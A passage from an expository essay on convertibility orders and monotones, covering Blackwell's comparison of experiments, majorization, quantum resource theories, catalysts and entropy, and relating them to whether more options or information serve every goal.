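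Even this depends on the class of decision problems. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) ranks experiments by their value in a different class. There, one experiment ranks at least as high as another exactly when some matrix, possibly with negative entries, turns the first into the second. This criterion allows the "impossible" flip, so the 80% test and the 90% test tie.

In the second pair, one test gives no false positives but detects only half of the patients who are ill. The other detects every patient who is ill but also gives a positive result for half of the healthy ones.

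Neither test is a garbling of the other. To imitate the test that misses nobody, the clerk must report a positive for every ill patient. Ill patients can get either result from the test without false alarms, so he must report a positive whatever result he receives. He then reports a positive for every healthy patient, instead of half of them. To imitate the test without false alarms, he must report a negative for every healthy patient. Healthy patients can get either result from the test that misses nobody, so he must always report a negative, and he detects no illness.

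By the theorem, there must be decisions for which each test is better. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, works through this pair of tests. Scaled up to 100 patients, half of them ill, its numbers fit a choice between two treatments. The mild treatment gains 8 points for each ill patient who gets it and loses 2 for each healthy one. The harsh treatment gains 4 and loses 6. The doctor's best total scores are:

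| Treatment | No test | Test with no false alarms | Test that misses nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 300 | 350 |
| Harsh | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If the treatment is mild, the doctor should treat every patient unless she is almost certain the patient is healthy. The test with no false alarms can never make her that certain, so she treats everyone whatever the result, and the test is useless to her. If the treatment is harsh, she should treat only patients she is fairly sure are ill, and the test with no false alarms is the better one.

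We can compare both pairs using a check from Blackwell's 1951 paper, which applies when there are two possible cases and each test has two results. For each test, we start from an even chance of illness and calculate the probability of illness after each result. One test is at least as useful as another exactly when the range between its two probabilities contains the other's range. The 90% test gives 10% and 90%, and this range contains the weaker test's range of 20% to 80%. The test with no false alarms gives 33% and 100%, and the test that misses nobody gives 0% and 67%, so neither range contains the other.

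QuantEcon also calculates that the two incomparable tests carry the same amount of information by the standard measure. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* explains that a test's usefulness depends on how much of its information is relevant to the decision.

When there are more than two possible cases, a small change to a test can undo a ranking. Suppose a test comes out positive with probability 0, ½ and 1 for three different diseases. Blackwell showed that it is at least as useful for every goal as another two-result test exactly when the other test's middle probability is the average of its outer two. This holds for a test with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but not if the middle figure is 0.51. The claim that better information is a convergent instrumental goal is therefore safest for an agent that only adds to its information, since a ranking that holds for every goal will be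 rare when an agent swaps one source for another.

### Guessing games in quantum theory

*Comparison of quantum statistical models* (Buscemi, 2010) extended Blackwell's theorem to quantum systems of finite size. *General Resource Theories in Quantum Mechanics and Beyond* (Takagi and Regula, 2019) proved a related result for resource theories in general, using guessing games as the tasks. A referee has a list of physical processes and a known probability of using each one. The player hands over a system in state A, the referee applies one of the processes to it, and the player measures the system and guesses which process it was. The paper showed that free operations can turn A into B exactly when A lets the player do at least as well as B does in every game of a certain family.

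The result requires three main assumptions. The first is that systems have finitely many dimensions. The second is that the resource theory is convex, meaning that a random choice between two free things is also free. The third, called the no-restriction hypothesis, is that every measurement mathematically consistent with the theory's states is physically possible. The result doesn't assume quantum mechanics, so it also covers other probabilistic theories of physics.

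Takagi and Regula built on a weaker result by Piani and Watrous, who showed that for every entangled state there is some guessing game in which it does better than any unentangled state. This shows that every entangled state is useful for something, but showing that one can be converted into another requires comparing the two across the whole family of games.

### Can extra options hurt?

The proof that convertibility implies usefulness assumes that extra options never make an agent worse off. The philosopher Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, thinks this is true but uninteresting, because cost-free abilities can't do harm "just in virtue of the meaning of 'cost-free'". If so, an extra option can harm an agent only when the agent can't ignore it or give it up without loss. This happens in at least three kinds of case.

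**Goals about the path.** The first proof covers only goals about the end state, so its conclusion can fail for goals that depend on the past. Suppose a monk wants never to have been rich. A rich man can give all his money away, so being rich ranks at least as high as being penniless, yet being rich serves the monk's goal worse. The proof applies again if the description of each state includes the relevant part of the past. A rich man can become "penniless but once rich" but not "penniless and never rich", so being rich no longer ranks above the latter. The more of the past that goals may depend on, the more such relations the order loses, and goals over whole histories would leave very few.

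**Time spent choosing.** A hungry diner may prefer a menu with ten dishes to one with 200 because it is quicker to read. This isn't a counterexample to the match between convertibility and usefulness. If she can find her usual dish at once and ignore the rest, the long menu does her no harm. If she has to search for it, she can't turn "long menu, ten minutes left" into "short menu, ten minutes left", because searching uses some of the ten minutes, so the convertibility order doesn't rank the long menu higher.

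Temptation works similarly. A man who has given up drinking may not want a bottle of whisky in the house. Tarsney makes the standard assumption that agents are certain their utilities won't change and that they will keep maximising expected utility. The bottle is harmless to such an agent. This man can't rely on himself to leave it alone later, so ignoring it isn't a free operation for him, though pouring it away immediately may be. This reply works, but it makes the order for a real person depend on willpower and attention, which a list of possessions leaves out.

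**Other agents.** Suppose a house is worth £100,000 to its owner, who cares only about her own money. It is worth £200,000 to the only buyer, who will make one final offer. If the owner is free to accept anything, the buyer can offer £101,000, and she does best to take it. But if she has signed a contract to give £100,000 to charity if she sells for less than £180,000, and the buyer knows this, an offer of £101,000 would leave her with only £1,000, so she would refuse it. The buyer then does best to offer £180,000, which still leaves him £20,000 better off. She gains £79,000 by making some of her options worse. The economist Thomas Schelling made commitments of this kind a central theme of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

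The two situations differ in what the buyer believes as well as in what the owner can do. If she can sign the contract and show it to him before he makes his offer, at no cost, she can turn the uncommitted situation into the committed one. Being uncommitted then ranks at least as high as being committed, as the proof requires. If she has no time to do this, she can't make the conversion, and the order doesn't rank being uncommitted above being committed.

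This reply concedes the most of the three. It is often clear that an agent could discard an extra option when nobody else is involved, but if other people respond to what the agent can do, discarding the option helps only if they notice in time and believe it. For example, a rich man who fears kidnappers would have to give his money away and make sure they knew he had.

Information can hurt in the same way. QuantEcon notes that a decision maker may prefer a less informative experiment if someone with different interests observes the result and needs a reason to report it. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that the decision maker sees the result herself.

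## Monotones and states that cannot be ranked

Looking for a way to turn A into B can take a long time, and a failed search proves little, because the right sequence of operations may be one that nobody has tried. A number can sometimes settle the matter at once. A monotone gives each state a number that never rises under free operations. In symbols, f is a monotone if

A ≥ B implies f(A) ≥ f(B).

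In the wood-and-grain market, the total number of units is a monotone, because every swap or discard lowers it by one. So we can tell without trying any swaps that (2, 0), which has two units, can never become (0, 3), which has three.

A state can't become one with a higher value of a monotone, but having the higher value doesn't by itself show that a conversion is possible. The holding (0, 3) has more units than (2, 0) but can't become it, since three units of grain can be traded for only one of wood. The number of states an agent can reach is also a monotone, because a state that can become B has all of B's options. Counting options can therefore rule out some conversions, although it can also mislead. From (2, 0) an agent can reach four states and from (3, 0) six, so (2, 0) can't become (3, 0).

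Some monotones rule out more conversions than others. A monotone that assigns the number 7 to every state satisfies the definition but rules out none. Gonda and Spekkens compare monotones by the impossible conversions they reveal, so f is at least as informative as g if f(A) < f(B) whenever g(A) < g(B). *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* describes a conservation law as a monotone whose value stays constant under conversion, such as the number of hydrogen atoms in a chemical reaction. If two collections of molecules contain different numbers of hydrogen atoms, neither can become the other, so this count alone shows that they are incomparable. An ordinary monotone can rule out conversion between two states in only one direction.

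### A complete family of monotones

A complete family is a set of monotones that together settle every question of convertibility. A ≥ B then holds exactly when f(A) ≥ f(B) for every f in the family. Every convertibility order has such a family. For each state T, let

M_T(A) = 1 if A can become T, and 0 if it can't.

Each of these is a monotone, because if A can become B and B can become T, then A can become T. To see that the family is complete, suppose that M_T(A) ≥ M_T(B) for every T, and take T to be B itself:

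B can become B by doing nothing, so M_B(B) = 1.

Therefore M_B(A) = 1, which means that A can become B.

This family is of little practical help. It has one monotone for each state, and calculating them all means working out every conversion that the monotones were meant to help us decide. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* likewise notes that proving a complete family exists is easy, but finding a reasonably small one whose members are easy to compute is usually much harder.

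M_T(A) is the value of A to an agent whose only goal is to be in T. Goals of this kind are the ones that made usefulness match convertibility. Other goals about end states also give monotones, because v(A), the value of the best state an agent can reach from A, never rises under free operations.

Every monotone also comes from a goal. If an agent values ending up in each state S at f(S), where f is a monotone, it can't do better than stay where it is, because no free operation can raise f. So v(A) = f(A). Gonda and Spekkens prove this equality for measures of resources, but they don't interpret f as an agent's final goal. Under that interpretation, a complete family of monotones corresponds to a set of agents such that A can be converted into B whenever A serves every agent in the set at least as well as B does.

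### Cost and yield

Besides the yield of a state, v(A), Gonda and Spekkens define its cost, which is the lowest value among the states that can become A. It is often convenient to look only at the values of some standard set of resources, which they call a "gold standard". Gonda explains the idea with a carrot. Its cost is the smallest amount of money that will buy one, and its yield is the largest amount that someone can sell it for. (If any two resources in the gold standard are comparable, as sums of money are, these measures are known as currencies.)

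Suppose wood is the gold standard in the wood-and-grain market. A unit of wood costs 1 and yields 1. A unit of grain costs 2 wood but yields 0, because the agent needs two units of grain to buy any wood. Cost and yield are both monotones, so wood can't become grain, which has a higher cost, and grain can't become wood, which has a higher yield.

Gonda gives a similar toy example, in which cost and yield form a complete family for four resources, but he warns that they don't always do so. In our market, they no longer do once the holdings get slightly larger. The holding (0, 2) costs 4 wood and yields 1, while (1, 1) costs 3 and yields 1. So (0, 2) ranks at least as high as (1, 1) on both measures, but it can't be converted into (1, 1).

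If nothing in the gold standard can be converted into A, Gonda and Spekkens set A's cost to infinity. A violinist's healthy left hand probably has an infinite cost in money, since no sum will buy her another, and its yield in money is hard to estimate but surely modest. Her hand and a large sum of money are then incomparable. A list of her assets in pounds would hide this, because it would have to assign the hand a finite value.

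### Two numbers for wood and grain

What does a holding of w wood and g grain cost in wood? The agent needs w units to keep and two more for each unit of grain, so the cost is w + 2g. By the same reasoning, its cost in grain is 2w + g. These two numbers are a complete family:

(w, g) can become (w′, g′) exactly when w + 2g ≥ w′ + 2g′ and 2w + g ≥ 2w′ + g′.

Both w + 2g and 2w + g are monotones. Swapping 2 wood for 1 grain leaves w + 2g unchanged and lowers 2w + g by 3. Swapping 2 grain for 1 wood leaves 2w + g unchanged and lowers w + 2g by 3. Discarding wood or grain lowers both quantities.

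For the other direction, suppose both inequalities hold:

If the target holding has no more wood and no more grain than the agent has, the agent discards the surplus.

If the target has b more units of grain, the first inequality means it has at least 2b fewer units of wood. The agent swaps 2b wood for b grain and discards any excess wood.

If the target has more wood, the second inequality gives the same result with the goods swapped. The target can't have more of both, because that would break both inequalities.

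| Holding | w + 2g | 2w + g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 6 |

The two numbers rank (1, 0) and (0, 1) in opposite orders, so those holdings are incomparable. The same is true of (2, 0) and (1, 1). The holding (3, 0) is at least as high as every other holding in the table on both numbers.

We can think of the two numbers as the values that a baker and a carpenter place on a holding. The baker values a unit of grain as much as two of wood, and the carpenter values a unit of wood as much as two of grain. If one holding serves both of them at least as well as another, it also serves every other agent at least as well, whichever of the infinitely many possible goals that agent has about what it ends up holding.

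The choice of agents matters, though, because agents who each want only one good can agree on a ranking that an agent who wants a combination of goods doesn't share. Suppose we had picked one agent who wants only wood and one who wants only grain. The holding (2, 0) can provide two units of wood or one of grain, while (1, 1) can provide one of either, so both agents rate (2, 0) at least as high as (1, 1). But an agent who wants to bake a loaf over a fire needs one unit of each, and can get that only from (1, 1).

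The free operations determine how many numbers a complete family needs. For the hermit, who can't trade, the family needs both w and g. For someone who can swap one for one, w + g is enough.

### Majorization

Probability distributions can be incomparable in the same way as goods. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and a player knows the probability that it is under each. Her free operation is to shuffle the cups at random without looking, for example by tossing a coin and swapping the first two cups if it lands heads. This turns the probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) into (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). Shuffling can spread the probabilities out but never concentrate them.

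The resulting order is called majorization. One distribution majorizes another if, when the probabilities in each are sorted from largest to smallest, every running total of the first is at least as large as the corresponding total of the second. By a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, this happens exactly when some random shuffle turns the first distribution into the second.

| Distribution | Largest | Two largest | All three |
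|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has the larger first total and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has the larger second total, so neither majorizes the other. The totals are the player's chances of finding the ball if she may lift one cup, two cups or three. She would therefore prefer the first distribution if she may lift one cup and the second if she may lift two.

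For any fixed number of cups, the running totals are a finite complete family. The same family settles some questions about entanglement. Gonda and Spekkens cite a result of Nielsen's about two laboratories that share a pure quantum state, one that isn't a random mixture of other states. Each such state has a list of probabilities, and a more even list means more entanglement. If telephone calls are free, one state can become another exactly when the other's list majorizes its own. Two states with the lists in the table are therefore incomparable and can't be ranked by entanglement.

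### When no finite family is enough

Even a simple order can need many monotones. The building with three doors needs three, and a building with 200 doors would need 200. To see why, compare the ring that has only the cellar key with the ring that has every key except that one. The larger ring can't open the cellar, so some monotone f in any complete family must be lower for it than for the cellar key alone. Suppose that the same f also did this for the attic. Then

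f(all but cellar) < f(cellar only) ≤ f(all but attic) < f(attic only) ≤ f(all but cellar),

so f(all but cellar) would be less than itself. Each door therefore needs its own monotone. Gonda and Spekkens use the same argument on an order with four states.

In some theories, no finite set of monotones is enough to determine which states can be converted into which. *Is there a finite complete set of monotones in any quantum resource theory?* (Datta, Ganardi and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every quantum resource theory in which some pure states are free and some other states aren't. The theorem covers monotones that are continuous and faithful. Continuous means that a tiny change in the state makes only a tiny change in the monotone's value, and faithful means that the value is zero for free states and positive for all others. The theorem also assumes, among other standard conditions,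 that a random mixture of free states is free and that any state can be converted into any free state.

The proof supposes that there is a finite complete family and derives a contradiction:

A state that isn't free can be mixed with enough noise to contain a little of every possible state, but not so much that it becomes free. Every monotone in the family is positive for this noisy state.

Now take a pure state that isn't free but is close to a free one. The monotones are continuous, so each is almost zero there. Since there are only finitely many monotones, we can choose the pure state close enough to the free one that every monotone is lower for it than for the noisy state.

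If the family were complete, a free operation could turn the noisy state into this pure state. That operation would have to turn every state in the mixture into the pure state. But one of those states is free, and free operations can't turn a free state into one that isn't free.

With infinitely many monotones the second step can fail, because each might require a closer pure state than the one before.

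Datta and colleagues describe three ways to get around the result. The first is to use infinitely many monotones. The second is to drop the requirement that monotones be continuous. In several theories, two monotones, at least one of them discontinuous, are then enough for the smallest quantum systems. The third is to allow catalysts, which are resources that a conversion requires but returns unchanged. In one theory, a single number then determines which conversions are possible, provided the catalyst may become correlated with the system and the procedure may have a vanishingly small error.

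The theorem doesn't apply to an agent's whole situation, because its proof depends on how quantum states mix. Still, it gives us reason not to assume that a short list, such as wealth, health and knowledge, must settle every comparison if we measure each item well enough.

Individual comparisons can still be possible without a finite complete family. Datta and colleagues mention a theory of entanglement in which no finite family of continuous and faithful monotones describes the whole order, but a standard computation can check whether any given state can become any other. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* considers an order with the reverse problem. Its elements are Turing machines, which are idealised computers, and T ≥ S if T can simulate S. The yes-or-no monotones form a complete family, as they do for every order, but nobody can compute this family or any other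 complete one. Doing so would solve the halting problem, which is to decide in general whether a program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this.

### The temptation to use one number

Two numbers are awkward to work with and 200 are worse, so people combine them into a single score. In the wood-and-grain market, an obvious choice is

score = w + pg,

where p is the price of grain in wood. If p is anywhere from ½ to 2, no swap raises the score, so it is a monotone. It never contradicts the order, but it adds to it. Any two numbers are comparable, so the score ranks every pair of holdings, including the pairs that the order leaves unranked. It places (0, 1) above (1, 0) if p is more than 1, places it below if p is less than 1, and ties the two if p is exactly 1. Nothing in the market picks out one of these prices. Whoever chose p chose the ranking.

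Setting p to 1 is not a neutral choice. It makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie, and a tie is a ranking in which each state is at least as good as the other. (10, 0) and (0, 10) also tie, so adding one unit of wood to the first makes (11, 0) score higher than (0, 10). But (11, 0) can provide at most five units of grain, so the extra wood gives someone who needs ten units of grain no reason to prefer it.

Better-established scores have the same problem. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is 1.5 bits for (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and about 1.52 bits for (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so by this measure the player with the first distribution is less uncertain about where the ball is. But if each player may lift two cups, she is less likely to find it than the player with the second distribution.

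Gonda and Spekkens write that any particular measure of a resource is typically an incomplete description of the convertibility order. They say earlier researchers sometimes tried to find the correct measure because they mistakenly believed there was "one measure to rule them all". A basic principle of Fritz's *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* is that a resource shouldn't be assigned a unique number as its value. One of his examples is lead, which is very useful for making batteries and also poisonous.

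A single score is appropriate when the trader can exchange wood and grain at a price p in both directions, because the score then reflects something she can do. But those exchanges are then free operations, so they add the missing rankings to the order itself, as they did for the trader who swaps one for one. Without such a market, p has to come from somewhere else. An average over many possible goals, such as the POWER measure that Alexander Turner and his co-authors use to study power-seeking, likewise needs a source for the probabilities of the goals, which play the role of the price.

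### Where the weights come from

Economists have studied what such weights would mean for one person. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers someone who chooses a set of options now and will pick one option from it later. She can rank any two sets, and she regards a set as at least as good as any of its subsets. She may also strictly prefer the union of two sets to either set alone. That would be odd if she already knew which option she would pick, because one of the two sets would contain it and the other would add nothing.

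Kreps needs one more condition: if adding some items to a set makes it no better, adding them to a larger set that contains it makes that set no better either. He proves that such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Her value for a set X is a sum over the tastes she might have:

V(X) = the sum, over possible tastes s, of weight(s) × the maximum of u_s(x) over all x in X.

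If X is the reachable set of a state, each maximum in the sum is the value of that state for one goal. The sum is therefore a weighted total of monotones, which is itself a monotone.

The keys show what the weights contribute. Suppose a woman will need something tomorrow from either the cellar or the attic, and doesn't yet know which. Getting it is worth 1, and q is the weight she gives to the cellar:

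| Ring | Value |
|---|---|
| Cellar key only | q |
| Attic key only | 1 − q |
| Both keys | 1 |

Having both keys is best for every q strictly between 0 and 1, as the order already implied. The order doesn't rank the cellar key against the attic key, and which is better depends entirely on q.

Kreps gets these extra rankings by assuming at the start that the person can rank any two sets. His theorem gives weights that reproduce the total order she already has, but it doesn't give a way to work out those weights from the fact that two keys are better than one.

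Even a complete record of how she ranks the sets doesn't determine what the weights mean, because, as Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, representations of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs. If she gives the cellar twice the weight of the attic, she may think she is twice as likely to need the cellar, or she may think she is equally likely to need either and care twice as much about what is in the cellar. Her choices among rings of keys would be the same in both cases.

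Later work uses richer data on a person's choices to learn more about her possible future tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enrich the options she chooses between, which makes the set of future tastes essentially unique, unlike in Kreps's model. Ahn and Sarver (2013) also use her later choices from the set she picked. If her behaviour shows that she anticipated these later choices correctly, it determines both the probabilities of the tastes and how much is at stake in each.

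These methods don't give us weights for the convergence thesis. They model one person who ranks sets for herself, whereas the thesis is about many agents with different final goals, none of whom chooses for the others. The weights would need both a probability for each goal and a common scale for different agents' utilities, and expected utility theory doesn't provide such a scale.

An observer who has to predict what an unfamiliar agent will do may reasonably supply both. An insurer who doesn't know which door a customer will need can still estimate q from other customers. The resulting ranking then depends partly on the observer. Two observers who agree on what every key opens can disagree about which key is more useful without either being wrong about the building.

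### Ignorance and the absence of a ranking

In the convertibility order, incomparability doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge. Calling (1, 0) and (0, 1) incomparable means that one unit of wood can't become grain and one unit of grain can't become wood. Someone who knew everything about the market would still call them incomparable.

Not knowing how two states compare is different from knowing that they are incomparable. A trader who calls two holdings incomparable may not have heard of a stall that swaps one for one, and finding it would show her that she was wrong. Similarly, a Turing machine T either can or cannot simulate another machine S, even in cases where nobody will ever find out which.

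Adding a small improvement doesn't show whether two things have no ranking or have one we don't know. Suppose two sealed jars contain roughly the same number of coins. If we drop another coin into one, we still can't say which has more, just as adding the office key to the cellar ring doesn't place it above the attic ring. We could open the jars and count the coins, but no count would show that either ring is better for every goal.

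The usefulness order needs a little more care because an observer may not know the agent's goal. If we learn that an agent wants something from the cellar, we know which key is better for that agent. This doesn't show that the cellar key is more useful in general, because we have replaced a large class of goals with a single goal.

A person who likes to keep her options open may have complete or incomplete preferences. In Kreps's model, she completely ranks the sets of options and acts as if she did not know her own future tastes. Kraus and Sagi model flexibility for agents with incomplete preferences, and their theory reduces to a standard one when the agent can completely order its future decisions. A wish for more options is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a hidden complete ranking.

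This answers the question of whether it is more useful to be rich in prison or penniless and free. If the prisoner can buy his way out and have money left over, being rich in prison may rank higher, and an observer who doesn't know whether the guards take bribes is missing a fact that affects the ranking. If he can't buy his way out, and the free man has no costless way to get rich, neither state can become the other. Someone whose only goal is to pay for a hospital does better with the money, and someone whose only goal is to walk by the sea does better outside. If the class of goals includes both, neither state is at least as useful as the other, and learning more about prisons or money won't change that.

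## When every two states can be ranked

The wood-and-grain market needs two numbers because some pairs of holdings are incomparable. If an order has no incomparable pairs, it is total, and one number may be enough. A total order would also give the convergence thesis its strongest form. Free operations could turn at least one of any two states into the other, and the state that can be converted would serve every goal about end states at least as well. Agents with such goals and the same free operations could then never disagree about which of two states is better, though some might be indifferent.

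A function f that assigns each state a single number captures an order if A ≥ B holds exactly when f(A) ≥ f(B). Any two numbers are comparable, so only a total order can have such an f. If there are finitely many states, every total order has one. We can construct it by numbering the states from lowest to highest, giving tied states the same number.

### Gold and sand

With infinitely many states, an order can be total and still have no such number. Fritz's *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* gives an abstract example, which we can picture as a market. A trader can exchange any amount of gold, however small, for as much sand as they want, but can't get any gold for sand. One holding can become another if it has more gold, or if it has the same amount of gold and at least as much sand. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries also compare the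 second letters of two words only if the first letters match.

The order is total, but no additive monotone captures it. (A monotone is additive if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), as prices are when shops give no bulk discounts.) One gram of gold can become n grams of sand for every n, so

f(1 gram of gold) ≥ n × f(1 gram of sand), for every n.

This is possible only if f(1 gram of sand) is zero or less. But then f would rank sand no higher than nothing, which would wrongly imply that an agent can turn nothing into sand.

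Without additivity, a single number can capture the order in some versions of the example. If gold comes only in whole grams, g + s/(1 + s) works for g grams of gold and s grams of sand, because the second term never reaches 1. If gold can come in any amount, no function f captures the order. For each amount of gold, f would have to assign a higher value to that gold with a gram of sand than to the gold alone, which leaves a gap between the two values. These gaps can't overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more possible amounts of gold than there are fractions.

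Fritz proves that an additive monotone captures an order exactly when the order is total and meets two more conditions:

- **Additions preserve a strict advantage.** If x ranks strictly above y, then x + z ranks strictly above y + z, for every z.
- **Small substitutions don't reverse a ranking.** Suppose x ranks strictly above y, and y strictly above z. If we replace a small enough fraction of a batch of x's with z's, the batch still ranks above the same number of y's. If we replace a small enough fraction of a batch of z's with x's, the batch still ranks below the same number of y's.

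The gold market breaks the condition about substitutions. Let x be a gram of gold, y a gram of sand and z nothing. A batch of a million copies of z ranks below a million copies of y, but replacing one copy of z with x puts the batch above the million copies of y.

Information can break the condition about additions. Knowing a secret ranks above not knowing it, but someone who already knows it gains nothing from hearing it again. If we add "hearing the secret" to both states, the strict ranking becomes a tie. Assigning 1 to knowing the secret and 0 to not knowing it still gives the right order, but these values can't be added, since hearing the secret twice isn't worth 2.

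When all of these conditions hold, f is unique apart from the choice of unit. Fritz points out that the conditions closely resemble those from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utility functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern combine outcomes in lotteries, whereas in Fritz's theorem combining two outcomes means having both. For example, someone may prefer a car to a bicycle but prefer a bicycle and a house to only a car.

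Whole situations don't add up as goods do, so we can only ask whether some number, additive or not, captures their order. Datta and colleagues show that quantum resource theories have no counterpart to the gold market. Under their standard assumptions, a single monotone determines which conversions are possible exactly when the theory is totally ordered.

### Buying and selling prices

Conversion rates provide one test of whether a market supports a single value for everything in it. The rate R(x → y) is the largest number of copies of y that an agent can get per copy of x, trading at any scale. Formally, this is the highest value that m/n can reach or approach when n copies of x can be converted into m copies of y.

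In the original market, 2 wood buy 1 grain and 2 grain buy 1 wood. The rates are therefore 1/2 in each direction, and a round trip returns

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

of what the agent started with. The product can't be more than 1 if the rates are finite. An agent that got back more wood than it started with could repeat the trip for ever, and would have an unlimited amount of wood. Fritz compares this to Carnot's reasoning about heat engines.

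Now suppose that a fairer market swaps 2 wood for 1 grain and also 1 grain for 2 wood. The rates are 1/2 and 2, and their product is 1. An agent with w wood and g grain can sell all its grain, which leaves it with w + 2g wood, and then buy any holding that costs no more than that. So

(w, g) can become (w′, g′) exactly when w + 2g ≥ w′ + 2g′.

The order is now total, and a holding's value is w + 2g. One unit of grain ranks above one unit of wood and ties with two units of wood.

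Fritz proves a general version for theories in which an agent can discard anything and can convert enough of some standard resource, written $, into anything else. A single additive value then exists exactly when, for every pair of resources, the conversion rates in the two directions multiply to 1, provided both rates are finite. Checking each resource against $ is enough. The condition then means that the least $ needed per copy of a resource equals the most $ obtainable per copy.

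This theorem uses "can become" in a looser sense than before, because the agent may also use tools, convert many copies of a state at once, and use up a small initial stock of resources. These allowances can make previously incomparable states comparable.

### Tools, scale and start-up capital

Timber and nails can't become a table, but timber, nails, a saw and a hammer can become a table, a saw and a hammer. The saw and the hammer are catalysts. In general, z is a catalyst if x can't become y but x + z can become y + z. An agent that can borrow z and return it gets the same benefit as one that owns it, so access to credit can replace owning tools.

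Having more copies of a state can make conversion possible without any tools. Suppose a wholesaler swaps 4 wood for 2 grain, in either direction, but never deals in smaller amounts. An agent can't swap 2 wood for 1 grain or the reverse, so the two holdings are incomparable. But an agent with two copies of either holding can swap them for two copies of the other.

Start-up capital matters when a conversion has a fixed cost. Suppose traders need a permit to enter the fairer market, and a permit costs 10 wood or 5 grain and never expires. A newcomer needs 12 wood to get 1 grain, but only 2,010 wood to get 1,000 grain. The wood or grain spent on the permit is what Fritz calls a "seed", a resource that the agent uses up in an amount that becomes negligible as the number of conversions grows. The permit itself is a catalyst. An agent that may use seeds can buy any such tool once and keep using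 it, which illustrates why it needs no separate allowance for catalysts in Fritz's theorem.

Additive monotones limit what these allowances can achieve. If f is additive and x + z can become y + z, then

f(x) + f(z) ≥ f(y) + f(z),

so f(x) ≥ f(y), and the catalyst has dropped out. If n copies of x can become n copies of y, dividing by n gives the same result. A seed drops out too, because its value per copy shrinks towards zero. Fritz also proves the converse under a mild condition, which holds in any theory with a standard resource of the kind described above. With all three allowances, x can become y exactly when f(x) ≥ f(y) for every additive monotone f.

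He derives a formula for rates from this, for resources that an agent can discard:

R(x → y) = the lowest value of f(x)/f(y), over all additive monotones f with f(y) ≠ 0.

(Strictly, the formula gives the rate when the agent may use seeds, and the "lowest value" may be a limit that no single f attains.) In the original wood-and-grain market, every additive monotone is a weighted sum of w + 2g and 2w + g, so we only need to check those two. For turning wood into grain, w + 2g gives a ratio of 1/2 and 2w + g gives 2. The lower is 1/2, which matches the rate we found directly.

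Two states can therefore remain incomparable even with the allowances. One unit of wood and one unit of grain stay incomparable in that market because the two additive monotones rank them in opposite orders. No stock of wood and grain, however large, changes this. Fritz expects theories with a single value to be quite rare even after all three allowances.

The allowances also suit goods better than situations, because a company can saw a thousand planks at once but nobody can pool a thousand copies of a situation such as being alive.

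### A catalyst made of entanglement

Entanglement can also act as a catalyst. *Entanglement-assisted local manipulation of pure quantum states* (Jonathan and Plenio, 1999) describes a conversion that two laboratories can perform only if they borrow extra entanglement, all of which they return.

The laboratories share a pure state and calls between them are free, so majorization again determines which conversions are possible. The starting state can be converted into the target exactly when none of its running totals is higher than the matching total for the target.

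In the standard example, the starting list is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and the target list is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). The first two running totals are 0.4 and 0.8 for the start, and 0.5 and 0.75 for the target. The start can't become the target because its second total is larger, and the target can't become the start because its first total is larger, so the states are incomparable.

Now the laboratories borrow a state whose list is (0.6, 0.4). To get the list for two states together, we multiply each entry in one list by each entry in the other. The running totals become:

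| Entries added | Start with catalyst | Target with catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

The start's total is never higher than the target's, so the conversion is possible, and the borrowed state comes back intact.

Jonathan and Plenio note that neither unentangled nor maximally entangled states are useful as catalysts. *Entanglement in quantum information theory* describes a large class of pairs that no catalyst can help. These include any pair where the start has a larger largest entry than the target, or a smaller smallest entry. The largest entry in a combined list is the product of the largest entries in the two separate lists, and the smallest is the product of the smallest. Adding the same catalyst to both states therefore multiplies their largest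 entries by the same number, and likewise their smallest, so it can't correct either problem.

The lists (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) were incomparable when the probabilities described a ball under three cups. They fail this check in both directions, so the two states stay incomparable whatever the laboratories borrow. The state with the first list can't become the other because 0.5 is more than 0.4, and the reverse is impossible because 0.2 is less than 0.25.

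### Entropy as a single value

Thermodynamics is the best-known case in which a single number ranks all states. Lieb and Yngvason (1999), in *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, start from an order on states, called adiabatic accessibility, and derive entropy from it. State Y is adiabatically accessible from state X if some process turns X into Y and its only net effect on the surroundings is an exchange of energy with a mechanical source, such as a weight that rises or falls. Entropy never falls in such a process, so its negative is a monotone in the sense used here.

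Their construction resembles weighing in that it compares a state with reference states, such as a kilogram of water at 0 °C and a kilogram at 100 °C. If we assign the cold water an entropy of 0 and the hot water an entropy of 1, the entropy of a kilogram at 50 °C is the largest share of hot water we can start with when the rest is cold and the whole kilogram has to end up at 50 °C. Mixing half a kilogram of each gives water at about 50 °C, so the largest share is at least 0.5. An ideal engine running on the temperature difference lets us start with more hot water, because it removes the extra energy by lifting a weight. The largest share is then about 0.54, so the water at 50 °C has an entropy of about 0.54.

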